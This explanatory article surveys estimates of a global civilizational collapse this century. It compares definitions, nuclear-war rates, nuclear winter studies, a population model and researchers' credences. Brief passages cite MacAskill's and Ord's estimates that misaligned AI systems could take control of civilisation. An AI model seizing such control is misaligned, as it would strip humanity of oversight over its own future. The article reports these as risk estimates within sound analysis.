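# How likely is a global collapse of civilization, short of human extinction, this century?

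## What the estimates count as a collapse

A global collapse of civilization is the worldwide failure of the systems that sustain civilization, with some people surviving. The critical systems are industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. Individual societies have collapsed many times, and some never recovered, but the modern world as a whole has not collapsed. Nobody can therefore calculate the chance of a global collapse from past cases. Estimates from researchers, forecasting platforms and surveys range from about 1 percent to 50 percent for the period before 2100.

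Much of that spread comes from definitions, and the following three estimates are compatible because they cover different events. The philosopher William MacAskill, in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, gives around 1 percent to a catastrophe that sends the world back to preindustrial technology. The British astronomer Martin Rees gave at least 50 percent to a "very severe setback to our civilization" in a 2017 conversation with Hulme, in *X-Risks and Human Destiny*. On Metaculus, a website where members post probabilities and build up a track record, Tamay's (2018) question *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* had a forecast of 35 percent in mid-2026.

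### The definitions side by side

Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse would lead to human extinction, gives the most exact definition. She counts a critical system as collapsed when it produces little or none of its usual output, and civilization as collapsed when almost all of the world's critical systems are down at the same time for more than six months. An event would probably not qualify if even one continent still had working power stations and a working government, however bad things were elsewhere. Her list of critical systems leaves out traditional farming, though, so a world of surviving subsistence farmers would still count as collapsed.

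MacAskill gives estimates for three events, while Rodriguez gives an estimate for one. The first is a major catastrophe with "billions dead", which is one of four courses he thinks the world could take by 2100, along with stagnation, steady growth and faster growth. The second is a return to preindustrial technology. The third is "the end of civilisation", which he doesn't define in the note. It seems to include extinction, because elsewhere in the note he gives reducing extinction risk as an example of extending civilization's life span. His figure for it excludes a takeover by misaligned AI systems, which he estimates separately. A return to preindustrial technology would very likely kill billions, so the three events overlap, and adding his figures together would count some futures twice.

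Tamay's question on Metaculus resolves yes if the human population falls by at least 10 percent in any five-year period before 2100, which today would mean a loss of roughly 800 million people. Related Metaculus questions define near-extinction as the same initial fall followed by a total fall of at least 95 percent within 25 years. A fall of 95 percent would leave about 400 million people alive. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from experts and practised forecasters, also defined a global catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and it counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

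Rees's estimate is famous, but the event it describes is the vaguest. In his 2003 book, he put the odds at no better than even that "our present civilisation on earth will survive" to the end of the century, a claim Tickell (2003) disputes in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. The book's subtitle turned this into a 50-50 threat to humanity's survival, which is a far worse event. By 2017 Rees's figure was still near 50 percent, but he was speaking of a severe setback, which a civilization can survive.

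The philosopher Toby Ord sets the strictest test on recovery. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) covers existential catastrophes, which permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord sorts them into extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization is intact but stuck in a terrible form. A collapse counts only if it is "truly unrecoverable", so he excludes "new dark ages", though they would be terrible. If every critical system on Earth failed in 2060 and the survivors' descendants rebuilt industry by 2600, Ord's one-in-six estimate would not include the event.

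| Source | Event | Period | Does extinction count? | Does recovery matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | Approximately all the world's critical systems down at once for over six months | No end date | A separate question | No; recovery is a separate question |
| What We Owe The Future | Catastrophe with billions dead | To 2100 | Not ruled out | No |
| What We Owe The Future | Return to preindustrial technology | To 2100 | No, someone must survive | No; recovery has its own credence |
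| What We Owe The Future | End of civilisation, leaving out AI takeover | To 2100 | Apparently yes | Not stated |
| Tamay, on Metaculus | Population falls by at least 10 percent within five years | To 2100 | Yes | No |
| Metaculus, near-extinction | The same fall, reaching at least 95 percent within 25 years | To 2100 | Yes | No |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | At least 10 percent of humanity dies within five years | To 2100 | Yes, and also a separate question | No |
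| Rees in 2003, quoted by Tickell | "Our present civilisation" fails to survive | To 2100 | Yes, by implication | Not stated |
| Rees in 2017, to Hulme | "Very severe setback" to civilization | To 2100 | Yes, by implication | No |
| Ord | Permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential | The next hundred years | Yes | Yes; a collapse counts only if it is never reversed |

The philosopher Hilary Greaves brings out a difficulty with Ord's condition. If the definition depends on what is actually lost in the end, people living through the aftermath of a collapse could not be sure whether they were in an existential catastrophe or a very long interruption. One case in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) is a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population at subsistence level, after which advanced technological civilization never re-emerges. Whether it never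 re-emerges cannot be settled by any forecasting date. Greaves leans towards a definition based on loss of expected value, which is the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event can then qualify when it happens, because it has made a good future much less likely, but the definition might also include some collapses from which people later recover.

### Deaths and system failure

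The Metaculus questions measure lost population, and Rodriguez's definition measures lost function. The two can come apart in either direction.

It is easy to imagine a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the Metaculus threshold, and leaves most critical systems running. Rodriguez considers one that kills half of humanity, perhaps a pandemic, but does not damage roads, power lines or the climate. She still expects critical systems to keep running in at least some places, since four billion people would remain to run them. Most of the experts she consulted thought that regional failures were plausible but that a failure of every system everywhere was exceedingly unlikely. Others disagreed, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization, and several academics in a Princeton group that studies global systemic risk. They argue that modern supply networks have gained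 efficiency by becoming more fragile. One expert told Rodriguez of a hypothesis that the world economy would collapse once 40 percent of people were dead or not working, but she could find no written source for it, and an economic collapse alone would not meet her definition of a collapse of civilization. Nobody has established how many deaths these systems could withstand.

The reverse could also happen, with systems failing before many people die. Rees told Hulme that in the Middle Ages plague could kill a third of the population while "the rest went on as before". In a modern country, he feared that a pandemic killing only one person in a thousand could overwhelm the hospitals and bring on social breakdown. He gave no model to support this, and social breakdown in one country falls far short of global collapse.

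A global collapse would probably lead to mass death. If the systems did fail after a catastrophe that killed half of humanity, Rodriguez expects several billion people to live at first on food already in shops and storage. After a period of hoarding and violence, those supplies would feed a smaller number for between one and ten years. She expects several tens of millions to survive indefinitely after that by farming, hunting and gathering. On her account, a global collapse would almost always pass the 10 percent threshold, though perhaps not within the five-year window, while many events could pass the threshold without causing a global collapse. A reader who accepts this should treat the forecast chance of 10 percent deaths as a rough upper limit on the chance of collapse, and expect the chance of collapse to be lower.

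EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines collapse as a drastic fall in either population or political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the whole world and for an extended period. Two people answering a survey with that wording could have quite different events in mind. The number of deaths required also varies. According to a footnote in the review *Extinction of the human species*, Bostrom and Cirkovic proposed calling a disaster a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at 10 percent of the population, which is about eighty times as many deaths.

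### Credences, conditions and annual rates

Most of the figures are credences, which are a person's subjective probabilities for a claim. Someone with a credence of 1 percent in a collapse is as confident of it as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of a hundred. A credence need not be based on a count of past events. MacAskill, who calls his own figures credences, warns that they carry "extraordinary amounts of uncertainty" and that he will probably disagree with several of them by the time the book is out. Rees, asked for the basis of his 50 percent, began by saying that "we can't really calculate it".

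A probability may also have a condition attached. The unconditional probability of collapse is its chance with nothing else assumed to have happened first. The conditional probability of collapse given nuclear war, written P(collapse | war), is its chance supposing that the war has taken place. The two fit together like this:

P(collapse) = P(war) × P(collapse | war) + P(no war) × P(collapse | no war)

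A high conditional probability can therefore be consistent with a small overall risk, if the condition is unlikely. The Metaculus question *Human extinction by 2100* (jzima, 2017) stood at 1 percent. A related question, with only 44 forecasters, stood at 22 percent, but that was the chance of extinction within 20 years *if* the population had already fallen below 400 million. If the chance of such a fall were 4 percent, the chance of both the fall and the extinction would be 0.04 × 0.22, a little under 1 percent, so the two forecasts would agree. Rodriguez's entire study is conditional, because she takes the catastrophe as given and does not estimate how likely it is.

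Some estimates come as an annual rate, the chance of an event in a single year. To turn one into a chance for the century, start from the chance of getting through a year safely, which is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years in a row is that number multiplied by itself n times, and whatever is left over is the chance of at least one event:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An invented rate of 0.5 percent a year over 75 years gives a 1 − 0.995^75, or about 31 percent, chance of at least one collapse. Multiplying 0.5 by 75 would give 37.5 percent, which is too high because it repeatedly counts futures with more than one collapse. Over 100 years the same rate gives about 39 percent, so an estimate for "the next hundred years" and one for "before 2100" can differ only because the periods differ in length. The formula assumes that the rate stays the same and that each year's outcome is independent of the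 others. If the rate changes, as it might with new weapons or a new treaty, the total chance is 1 minus the product of each year's chance of avoiding a collapse.

### Collapse, extinction and recovery

The chance of a global collapse is different from the chance that a collapse leads to extinction, and from the chance that survivors return to industrial technology. Rodriguez separates the three. Her extinction study leaves out the chance of the initial catastrophe, and it leaves to other work the possibility that survivors remain in permanent technological stagnation.

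Rodriguez estimates the chance of extinction with the same arithmetic as the compounding formula, using groups of people in place of years. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds for each, it would be 45 percent. Rodriguez thinks 99 percent is far too pessimistic for groups that large. She also points out that the calculation treats the groups' fates as independent. A long global winter or a spreading disease would strike many of them together, so the true chance of extinction would be higher than calculated.

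Recovery depends on different factors than collapse does. MacAskill estimates its likelihood separately, and his estimate is lower if people have already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels by the time of the collapse. Recovery also has no natural deadline. A collapse in 2090 could count in every forecast that ends in 2100, even if any recovery took centuries.

An invented example shows how far the quantities can diverge. Put the chance of a global collapse this century at 20 percent. Suppose that after a collapse there is a 2 percent chance of extinction, a 3 percent chance that people survive but never regain industry, and a 95 percent chance of recovery. Then:

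- the chance of a collapse followed by extinction is 0.20 × 0.02, or 0.4 percent;
- the chance of a collapse that survivors never reverse is 0.20 × 0.03, or 0.6 percent;
- the chance of a collapse followed by recovery is 0.20 × 0.95, or 19 percent.

Only the first two, which total 1 percent, would count toward an estimate of existential catastrophe. The EA Forum, like Ord, counts a collapse only if it is both global and irreversible. Someone else might reach the same 1 percent from a 2 percent chance of collapse and an even chance of recovery. The two people would agree on the chance of existential catastrophe through collapse, but differ by a factor of ten on how likely civilization is to collapse.

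## Calculations from nuclear risk, system models and history

One way to calculate the chance of a global collapse is to multiply the estimated rate of a hazard by the chance that it would make civilization fail worldwide. Nuclear war suits this method because researchers have estimated its annual rate. Luisa Rodriguez, whose strict definition of collapse comes first in the table above, studied the rate of nuclear war in one project and the aftermath of catastrophes in another, but she did not give a probability of collapse in either.

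### How often nuclear war might happen

Rodriguez estimated the chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1 percent a year and of a US-Russia exchange at about 0.38 percent a year in *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, which she wrote in 2019 for the research organization Rethink Priorities. Both figures are simple averages of a few very different numbers.

She used four sources to estimate the yearly chance of any nuclear war. The United States had used nuclear weapons in one war in 74 years, or 1.4 percent a year. A 2008 survey of experts on catastrophic risk implied a 0.39 percent yearly chance of a nuclear war killing at least a million people. Experts surveyed by US Senator Richard Lugar in 2005 gave a nuclear attack a 10 percent chance within five years and 20 percent within ten, or a little over 2 percent a year. Good Judgment Inc., a company whose forecasters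 have strong track records, gave a 1 percent chance of a fatal nuclear attack by a state before 2021, or 0.4 percent a year. With the Lugar survey's two figures counted as one source, the four average 1.1 percent a year.

The US-Russia figure has only three inputs:

- Barrett, Baum and Hostetler studied false alarms and accidents and arrived at 0.9 percent a year for an accidental war, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent.
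- Fifty national security experts gave an exchange a 4.72 percent chance within 20 years, or 0.24 percent a year. The survey report had typing errors, and Rodriguez had to guess whether the period was 20 years or 25.
- Good Judgment's forecasters thought that, if a fatal attack did happen before 2021, there was a 3 percent chance of a death in Russia. Multiplied by the 1 percent above and spread over the period, that is 0.01 percent a year.

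Readers of Rethink Priorities' study on the EA Forum objected to how it averaged its three probabilities. The largest is ninety times the smallest, so it largely determines the arithmetic mean, which would still have been 0.3 percent if the other two had been zero. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, gives equal weight to tenfold errors in either direction. It comes to 0.13 percent, about a third of the published figure. One commenter preferred to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives nearly the same result as the geometric mean for probabilities this small.

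The arithmetic mean can also be defended, because someone who believes that one of the three sources is right, but has no idea which, should adopt it as their own probability. Rodriguez gave a different reason for using it. She wrote that formal Bayesian updating would have been better but that she didn't have time for it. For nuclear war in general, the choice of mean matters much less because the inputs are closer together. Their geometric mean is about 0.8 percent.

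The close calls are also hard to interpret. In 1960 a US warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty, but the cause was the rising moon. Barrett and his colleagues treated events like this as wars that nearly happened. Rodriguez noted that these incidents often ended with officers finding no second sign of an attack and declaring a false alarm. That could mean the checks work, though she called it very weak evidence. It is also unclear how many recent close calls are still secret.

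### The missing link between war and collapse

Rodriguez's second project, funded by the Forethought Foundation, is her 2020 extinction study, which takes the catastrophe as given. Rodriguez worked through three cases, asking each time whether humanity would die out within about a generation:

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
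| 90 percent | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and severe cooling, as after a nuclear war | Very unlikely |
| 99.99 percent | 800,000 | The same, perhaps with biological weapons as well | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not once the population falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people. These are judgements about survival, and the 50 percent case is the only one in which she discussed whether civilization would collapse. She and most of her experts thought it would not. In the nuclear case she went straight to whether the survivors could feed themselves.

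*Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a podcast interview, gives no overall probability of a global collapse this century. The 90 or even 99 percent confidence that Wiblin mentions is about recovery after a collapse. The interview also covers two climate scenarios. In one, technology stagnates while emissions continue. In the other, an arms race drives up emissions and then ends in war. Rodriguez found both plausible but said "I don't know how likely they are".

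Her annual rate can still go into a calculation, as long as the missing number is stated as an assumption. At a constant 0.38 percent a year, the chance of at least one US-Russia exchange in the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 is 1 − 0.9962^74, or about 25 percent. With the geometric mean of 0.13 percent, it is about 9 percent. The table multiplies each result by three assumed chances that an exchange would cause a global collapse.

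| Assumed chance of collapse, given an exchange | Chance of both by 2100, at 0.38 percent a year | Chance of both by 2100, at 0.13 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.25 percent | 0.09 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.5 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 12 percent | 5 percent |

The choice of mean changes the answer by less than a factor of three, while the assumed conditional probability of collapse changes it by a factor of fifty, and nobody has measured that probability. The 2008 survey provides some indirect evidence. Its experts thought a nuclear war killing a billion people was about 30% as likely as one killing a million, so they must have expected a substantial share of large nuclear wars to become global disasters. But a billion deaths is not the same as a collapse of critical systems. The table also leaves out wars between other nuclear powers and every cause of collapse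 besides nuclear war, so even a correct row would not give the total risk. Rodriguez also admits that the risks in different years are not really independent.

### Deaths, smoke and famine

The explosions themselves would probably not bring down civilization worldwide. Rodriguez's *Updated estimates of the severity of a nuclear war* puts direct deaths in a US-Russia exchange at about 51 million, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 75 million. That is less than 1 percent of humanity. The argument that nuclear war could cause a global collapse therefore depends largely on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests for years.

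Rodriguez (2019), in *How bad would nuclear winter caused by a US-Russia nuclear exchange be?*, estimated that such an exchange would produce 13 to 67 million tonnes of smoke, cool the world by 1.6 to 4.2 degrees Celsius, and cause 2.7 to 7.5 billion people to starve. The upper figure was close to the world's population at the time.

A larger study came out in 2022. According to Common Dreams' *Full-Scale Nuclear War Between US and Russia Could Cause 5 Billion* (2022), its researchers found that a US-Russia war would cut the world's production of calories by 90 percent about four years later. The scenarios on the *Nuclear Famine Project* website show what the result depends on:

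| Smoke, million tonnes | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 0.9 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The widely reported figure of five billion deaths comes from the table's bottom row, which has more than twice as much smoke as the top of Rodriguez's range. She expected the two countries to aim mainly at each other's missile silos and bases, which contain much less to burn than cities do. For a given amount of smoke, though, her famine estimate is higher than the table's. In the table, a war that produces 47 million tonnes of smoke leaves 2.5 billion people without food, which is below the low end of her famine estimate. Part of the gap may be because the table uses the assumptions that give the fewest deaths.

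Scientists also dispute how much smoke would rise high enough to last. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Jon Reisner simulated the fires from an India-Pakistan war and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a global winter. Alan Robock and other nuclear winter researchers replied that the team had modelled a thinly built area with too little fuel for a firestorm. In her famine estimate for Rethink Priorities, Rodriguez assumed that the nuclear winter research was right, and warned that the expected harm would be substantially lower if its critics were correct. She later told Wiblin and Harris that if the field was biased, it probably overstated the effects, because much of the work dates from the 1980s, when arsenals were far larger and alarming results served a good cause. But she added that clouds are very hard to model, so the research could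 also understate the effects.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a 2025 report from the US National Academies, traces the effects of nuclear weapons through fires, smoke and climate to food, and finds large gaps in knowledge about this sequence. A United Nations scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027.

Even if the pessimists are right about the smoke, billions of deaths would not guarantee a global collapse in Rodriguez's sense, because the damage would be uneven. Rodriguez cites models in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30 degrees in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10 degrees in the Southern, a much colder world than her own smoke estimate implies. Even then she expects farming to remain possible in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and Central Africa. Australia exports food and energy. New Zealand would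 run short of imported fuel and computer chips, but she saw little reason for its government to fall unless someone invaded. If either country kept its power stations and its government, a nuclear winter could easily fit MacAskill's description of a catastrophe with "billions dead" without meeting Rodriguez's definition of a collapse. The row of the worked example that applies therefore depends partly on which of these two events the reader has in mind.

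### A model of forests and population

Some researchers skip individual hazards and model the whole system. The physicists Mauro Bologna and Gerardo Aquino did this in a 2020 paper, *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, and concluded that humanity has less than a 10 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse, even on their most optimistic estimate. Their model has two linked equations, in which N is the world's population and R is the area of forest:

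dN/dt = rN(1 − N/βR)

dR/dt = r′R(1 − R/R₀) − aNR

In the first equation, population grows at a rate r until it nears a ceiling, βR, proportional to the remaining forest, R. In the second, forest regrows slowly towards its original area, R₀, while people clear it at a rate that rises with their numbers. Because regrowth is so slow, the population overshoots the falling ceiling and then crashes. With the paper's chosen values, the point of no return is a few decades away.

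The model adds technological progress, which advances with random jumps, to these equations. Humanity escapes the crash if it first learns to capture energy on the scale of the Sun's whole output, and the probability is the share of runs in which it does.

Both halves of the model are open to serious objections. Forest area does not determine how many people the Earth can feed, and much forest clearing has increased the food supply by making room for farms. People in the model cannot respond to scarcity by protecting forests, changing fuels or having fewer children, although population growth has been slowing for decades. The model also assumes a starting loss of roughly 200,000 square kilometres of forest a year, which counts clearing but leaves out regrowth and planting. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization put the net loss in the 2010s at about 47,000 square kilometres a year. At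 that pace the world's 40 million square kilometres of forest would last more than 800 years. The only way to avoid collapse in the model is a technology that nobody is close to building, so a world that stopped cutting down its forests could not count as a success. The figure of 90 percent follows from these choices and should carry very little weight as a forecast.

### The lifespans of past civilizations

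A simpler calculation starts from the average lifespan of past civilizations, which MacAskill cites as 336 years in What We Owe The Future. If a civilization has the same chance of ending each year, that chance is 1 in 336, or about 0.3 percent. The chance of it ending within 74 years is then 1 − (1 − 1/336)^74, or about 20 percent.

The average lifespan includes endings much smaller than a global collapse. It comes from Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse and whose definition of a civilization includes a continuous political structure and military dominance of its region. On that definition, a civilization can end when its state breaks up, even if most of its people go on farming the same fields. A global collapse requires nearly every region to fail at once, but when the Western Roman Empire fell, the Eastern Empire carried on, and so did societies elsewhere that had little to do with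 Rome.

The chance of global collapse depends heavily on how closely regions are linked. In an invented example, the world has five regions, each with a 20 percent chance of collapse by 2100. If their fates are independent, the chance that all five collapse is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000, and the chance that they collapse at the same time is even lower. If they are so tightly linked that one collapse causes the rest, the chance that all five collapse is at least 20 percent. We cannot infer from the historical average where the modern world lies between these two cases.

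The Black Death is the usual evidence that societies can survive enormous losses. It killed about half of Europe's people, and Europe was doing reasonably well within a few centuries. As Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris, the shortage of labour let the poor demand higher wages and more rights, and some scholars see this as a distant cause of the Industrial Revolution. Europe's recovery is good evidence that mass death need not destroy a farming society. Survivors had about twice as much land each, and most already knew how to work it. The recovery is much weaker evidence about a society whose cities depend on electricity for food and water, and whose electricity supply depends on parts from another continent.

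Those links are the main argument that the past makes the future look too safe, because failures can spread through them. Rodriguez accepts that a blackout in one place could plausibly cause a blackout in another. Food stocks are also thin. In the interview she says that if half of humanity died, the food in shops and grain stores, shared equally, would last the survivors a week or two. Her 2020 study put it at several months to a year, so these numbers are rough. Quick recoveries from local disasters may also mislead. Trains were running in Hiroshima about two days after the bomb, but nearby cities had sent volunteers and equipment, and a global collapse would leave no undamaged neighbours to help.

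Rodriguez replies that the damage from interdependence has a limit. Once the links have broken, the survivors live in separate groups, as people did before industry, and a disaster in one group no longer spreads to the others. This is a strong argument against extinction but a much weaker one against collapse, because the protection begins only after the systems have failed. To judge how easily they would fail, she tried to ask power companies how much of the grid a tiny remaining staff could keep running, but none of them would talk to her.

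## Estimates by individual researchers

Nobody has measured the chance that a war, or anything else, would cause every region to collapse at once, so several researchers, including William MacAskill, Martin Rees and the geographer Jared Diamond, have relied on their own judgement.

### MacAskill's figures

MacAskill lists his credences in an endnote to chapter 2 of What We Owe The Future, which came out in 2022.

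| Event | Credence |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe this century that leaves billions dead | 10 percent |
| A catastrophe this century that returns the world to preindustrial technology | Around 1 percent |
| The end of civilisation this century, leaving out AI takeover | 0.1 to 1 percent |
| Misaligned AI systems take control of civilisation this century | Around 3 percent |
| Recovery from a return to preindustrial technology, with today's natural resources | 95 percent or more |
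| The same recovery, with the easily accessible fossil fuels used up | Below 90 percent |

The 1 percent lies almost entirely inside the 10 percent, so the conditional probability is 0.01 / 0.10, or one in ten. MacAskill therefore seems to think that about nine in ten catastrophes on that scale would leave industrial technology working somewhere. The ratio is rough, because "around 1 percent" might mean anything from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, which would put the ratio between one in twenty and one in seven. It also depends on whether an AI takeover would kill billions. If it would, takeover accounts for 3 of the 10 percentage points, and the ratio among the remaining catastrophes is about one in seven.

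The chance of a collapse that survivors never reverse is the 1 percent chance of collapse multiplied by the chance that they fail to recover. With today's resources, it is at most 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05 percent (1 in 2,000). If people have already burned the easily accessible fossil fuels, it is more than 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1 percent (1 in 1,000).

MacAskill does not define "the end of civilisation", but given this arithmetic he probably means a permanent end. If he counted a temporary loss of industry, that alone would bring his estimate to about 1 percent, the top of his range, leaving none of the risk for extinction. If he means a permanent end, unrecovered collapse accounts for at most half of the risk at the bottom of his range and at most a twentieth at the top, and most of the rest is presumably extinction.

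He gives no calculation for the 1 percent. Chapter 6 of the book discusses collapse and draws on Rodriguez's research, but her work is mainly about whether people would survive a catastrophe and rebuild, so it supports the 95 percent much better than the 1 percent.

Her annual rates allow a rough check of MacAskill's 1 percent total. At 0.38 percent a year, the chance of a US-Russia nuclear exchange by 2100 is about 25 percent. His total would then require that no more than 4 percent of such exchanges send the world back to preindustrial technology, even if nothing else could do so. At the lower rate of 0.13 percent a year, the limit is about 11 percent. Those limits are plausible for someone who expects Australia or New Zealand to keep its power stations running through a nuclear winter. Someone who thinks one exchange in four would end industry everywhere would need a total of at least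 2 percent at the lower rate, or 6 percent at the higher rate.

MacAskill treats his estimates as tentative. He expected to disagree with several of them by publication, and he writes that many of the claims are vague and that other people could reasonably have very different views. He has also changed his estimates before. In a podcast interview, he put total existential risk this century at 1 percent, according to Aird's (2020) database of published estimates. About two years later, he put the risk of AI takeover alone at 3 percent.

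### Rees, Diamond and Kemp

In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, Rees was pessimistic partly because technology was creating new weapons and new ways to cause a disaster by accident. He also worried about supply chains, because cities would quickly become uninhabitable if a catastrophe cut off power and food.

Aird converts Rees's 50 percent over 97 years into an annual rate of 0.71 percent, more than twice the 0.3 percent implied by the average lifespan of past civilizations. If the rate had stayed constant, the chance for the years from 2027 to 2100 would be about 41 percent, because fewer years remain. Yet in 2017, with 83 years left, Rees still put the chance near 50 percent. Perhaps he thought the danger had grown, or perhaps the "very severe setback" he had in mind by then was a milder event. He may also have meant the figure only as "about even".

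Nuclear war alone would not justify his 50 percent estimate. Even if every US-Russia nuclear exchange caused a collapse, Rodriguez's higher rate would put the chance of collapse from such an exchange at only 25 percent. To reach 50 percent, all other causes together would need a one in three chance of producing a collapse by 2100. Engineered pandemics might account for some of that, but 50 percent is hard to defend as an estimate of global collapse in the strict sense.

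Jared Diamond wrote *Collapse*, a book about why past societies failed. In a New York Magazine interview, partly reproduced in *Jared Diamond* (Zeringue, 2019), he gave a 49 percent chance that "the world as we know it will collapse by about 2050". He argues that people are using up most of the world's fisheries, farmland, topsoil and fresh water faster than these can renew themselves. He says this can continue for a few decades, and that by about 2050 people will either have found a sustainable course or it will be too late to find one.

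Diamond explained the number differently to Dunker in *Jared Diamond on the Global Climate Crisis and the Case for Hope*. He called himself an optimist and said this meant a 51 percent chance of "a world worth living in" thirty years later, and a 49 percent chance of a world in which you wouldn't want to be alive. So the figure seems to mean that he is very slightly hopeful. The 49 percent could also include worlds that are miserable for most people but still have working power grids and governments.

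Diamond's argument is weakest where it moves from depletion to collapse. When a resource runs short, people can use less of it, find a substitute or manage it better, and his own examples include societies that did. Iceland's settlers took nearly two centuries to learn how fragile its volcanic soil was, then limited how many sheep they grazed on it. The Pacific island of Tikopia has supported about a thousand people for some 3,200 years. These are small places where the people who damaged the land also suffered for it, which is much less true of ocean fishing or carbon emissions. Still, they show that a society can stop using resources unsustainably before it collapses.

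Diamond bases his case for a worldwide collapse on trade. When the Maya cities fell, nobody outside the region noticed, but he told Dunker that if the most powerful society fell today, others would fall with it. He also recognized that connections can help, as when Somalia kept receiving outside aid after its government collapsed.

Diamond's 49 percent should not be extrapolated to 2100, because he thinks the danger is concentrated in the next few decades and that humanity's prospects are good if it gets through them. Spread evenly over 31 years, his estimate is about 2.1 percent a year, and the same rate would give 83 percent by the end of the century. In February 2025 he still called himself a "cautious optimist" in Asahi Glass Foundation's *Words of wisdom by the Intellectual Giant, Professor Jared Diamond*, but he did not give a number.

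Luke Kemp, who calculated the 336-year average lifespan of civilizations, sounds more pessimistic than either of them. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he studies the fall of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years and argues that inequality and self-serving elites made them fragile. Futurism's *Rude Awakening* quotes him as saying that "self-termination is most likely", but also that nobody can put a date on it. His forecast therefore can't be converted into a probability for this century. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year, collapse would be more likely than not within 700 years but would have only a 7 percent chance of happening by 2100. "Self-termination" could also mean extinction rather than a collapse that people survive.

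### Why Ord's one in six is not an estimate of collapse

Ord's total for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, about 17 percent, often appears beside these figures. More than half of it comes from AI. In March 2020 he told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that he saw a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 percent chance that they would then lose control of their future, which gives 10 percent overall. Systems that took control in this way might well keep the power stations running, so this part of the total need not involve a collapse of civilization.

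His figure for nuclear war, by contrast, leaves out temporary collapses. Aird quotes him as giving a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war within the century, and a 2 percent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. Only the product, 0.1 percent, goes into the total. The remaining 4.9 percent covers wars from which humanity eventually recovers, including any that cause a temporary global collapse. Because the total omits such collapses and includes events that are not collapses, it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance of a global collapse.

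In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated, for each hazard, the probability that within a hundred years it would either kill everyone or cause civilization to collapse and never recover. The table shows their figures, as Aird records them, beside Ord's, which are for a similar kind of event.

| Hazard | Pamlin and Armstrong | Ord |
|---|---|---|
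| Asteroid impact (Ord includes comets) | 0.00013 percent | 0.0001 percent |
| Supervolcano | 0.00003 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Nuclear war | 0.005 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Climate change | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent |
| AI | 0 to 10 percent | 10 percent |

The two sources nearly agree about asteroids, which astronomers can count and whose orbits they can calculate. They differ by a factor of 20 on nuclear war and about 300 on supervolcanoes. Both estimate the likelihood of roughly the same outcome over the same period, so differences in definition can't explain much of these gaps.

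Pamlin and Armstrong also considered "global system collapse" as a risk separate from any one hazard. They decided that the chance of it reaching their threshold could not be quantified. This leaves a serious gap in any total built from separate hazards, because a failure that spreads through trade, power and finance might not need a single large disaster to start it.

### How much weight these judgements can bear

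Similar estimates from several people would be stronger evidence if they had reached them separately. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are probably not very independent, because many of the people who made them had seen each other's figures or talked to each other at length. In What We Owe The Future, for example, MacAskill calls Ord a friend and colleague and says their worldviews are broadly very similar. He describes several of their disagreements, including those over AI, pathogens and great-power war, as "inside baseball".

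Estimates can also seem to agree only because of how they are worded. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, lists three examples of high estimates: Ord's one in six, a 50 percent chance of "civilizational collapse" from Rees, and a median of 19 percent for human extinction from a 2008 conference. These estimates are of three different events. Aird groups a similar mixture under total risk and calculates an average of about 18 percent a century. Because most of the estimates in each of his categories are not of exactly the same thing, as he acknowledges, the average has no clear meaning.

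The database contains almost no estimates for a collapse from which people recover. When Aird last updated it, in May 2020, its sheet for less extreme outcomes had no entry under total risk. He explained that he was most concerned with existential risk and had not yet taken the time to collect many other estimates.

Estimates can differ enormously even when the question is clear. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. In a 2020 reply, James Fodor put the chance of extinction from the same cause at 0.0002 percent, more than 16,000 times lower. The two events differ slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the gap, so at least one estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Ord had said that his figures were meant to show the right order of magnitude, and Fodor said that his own should not be taken very seriously.

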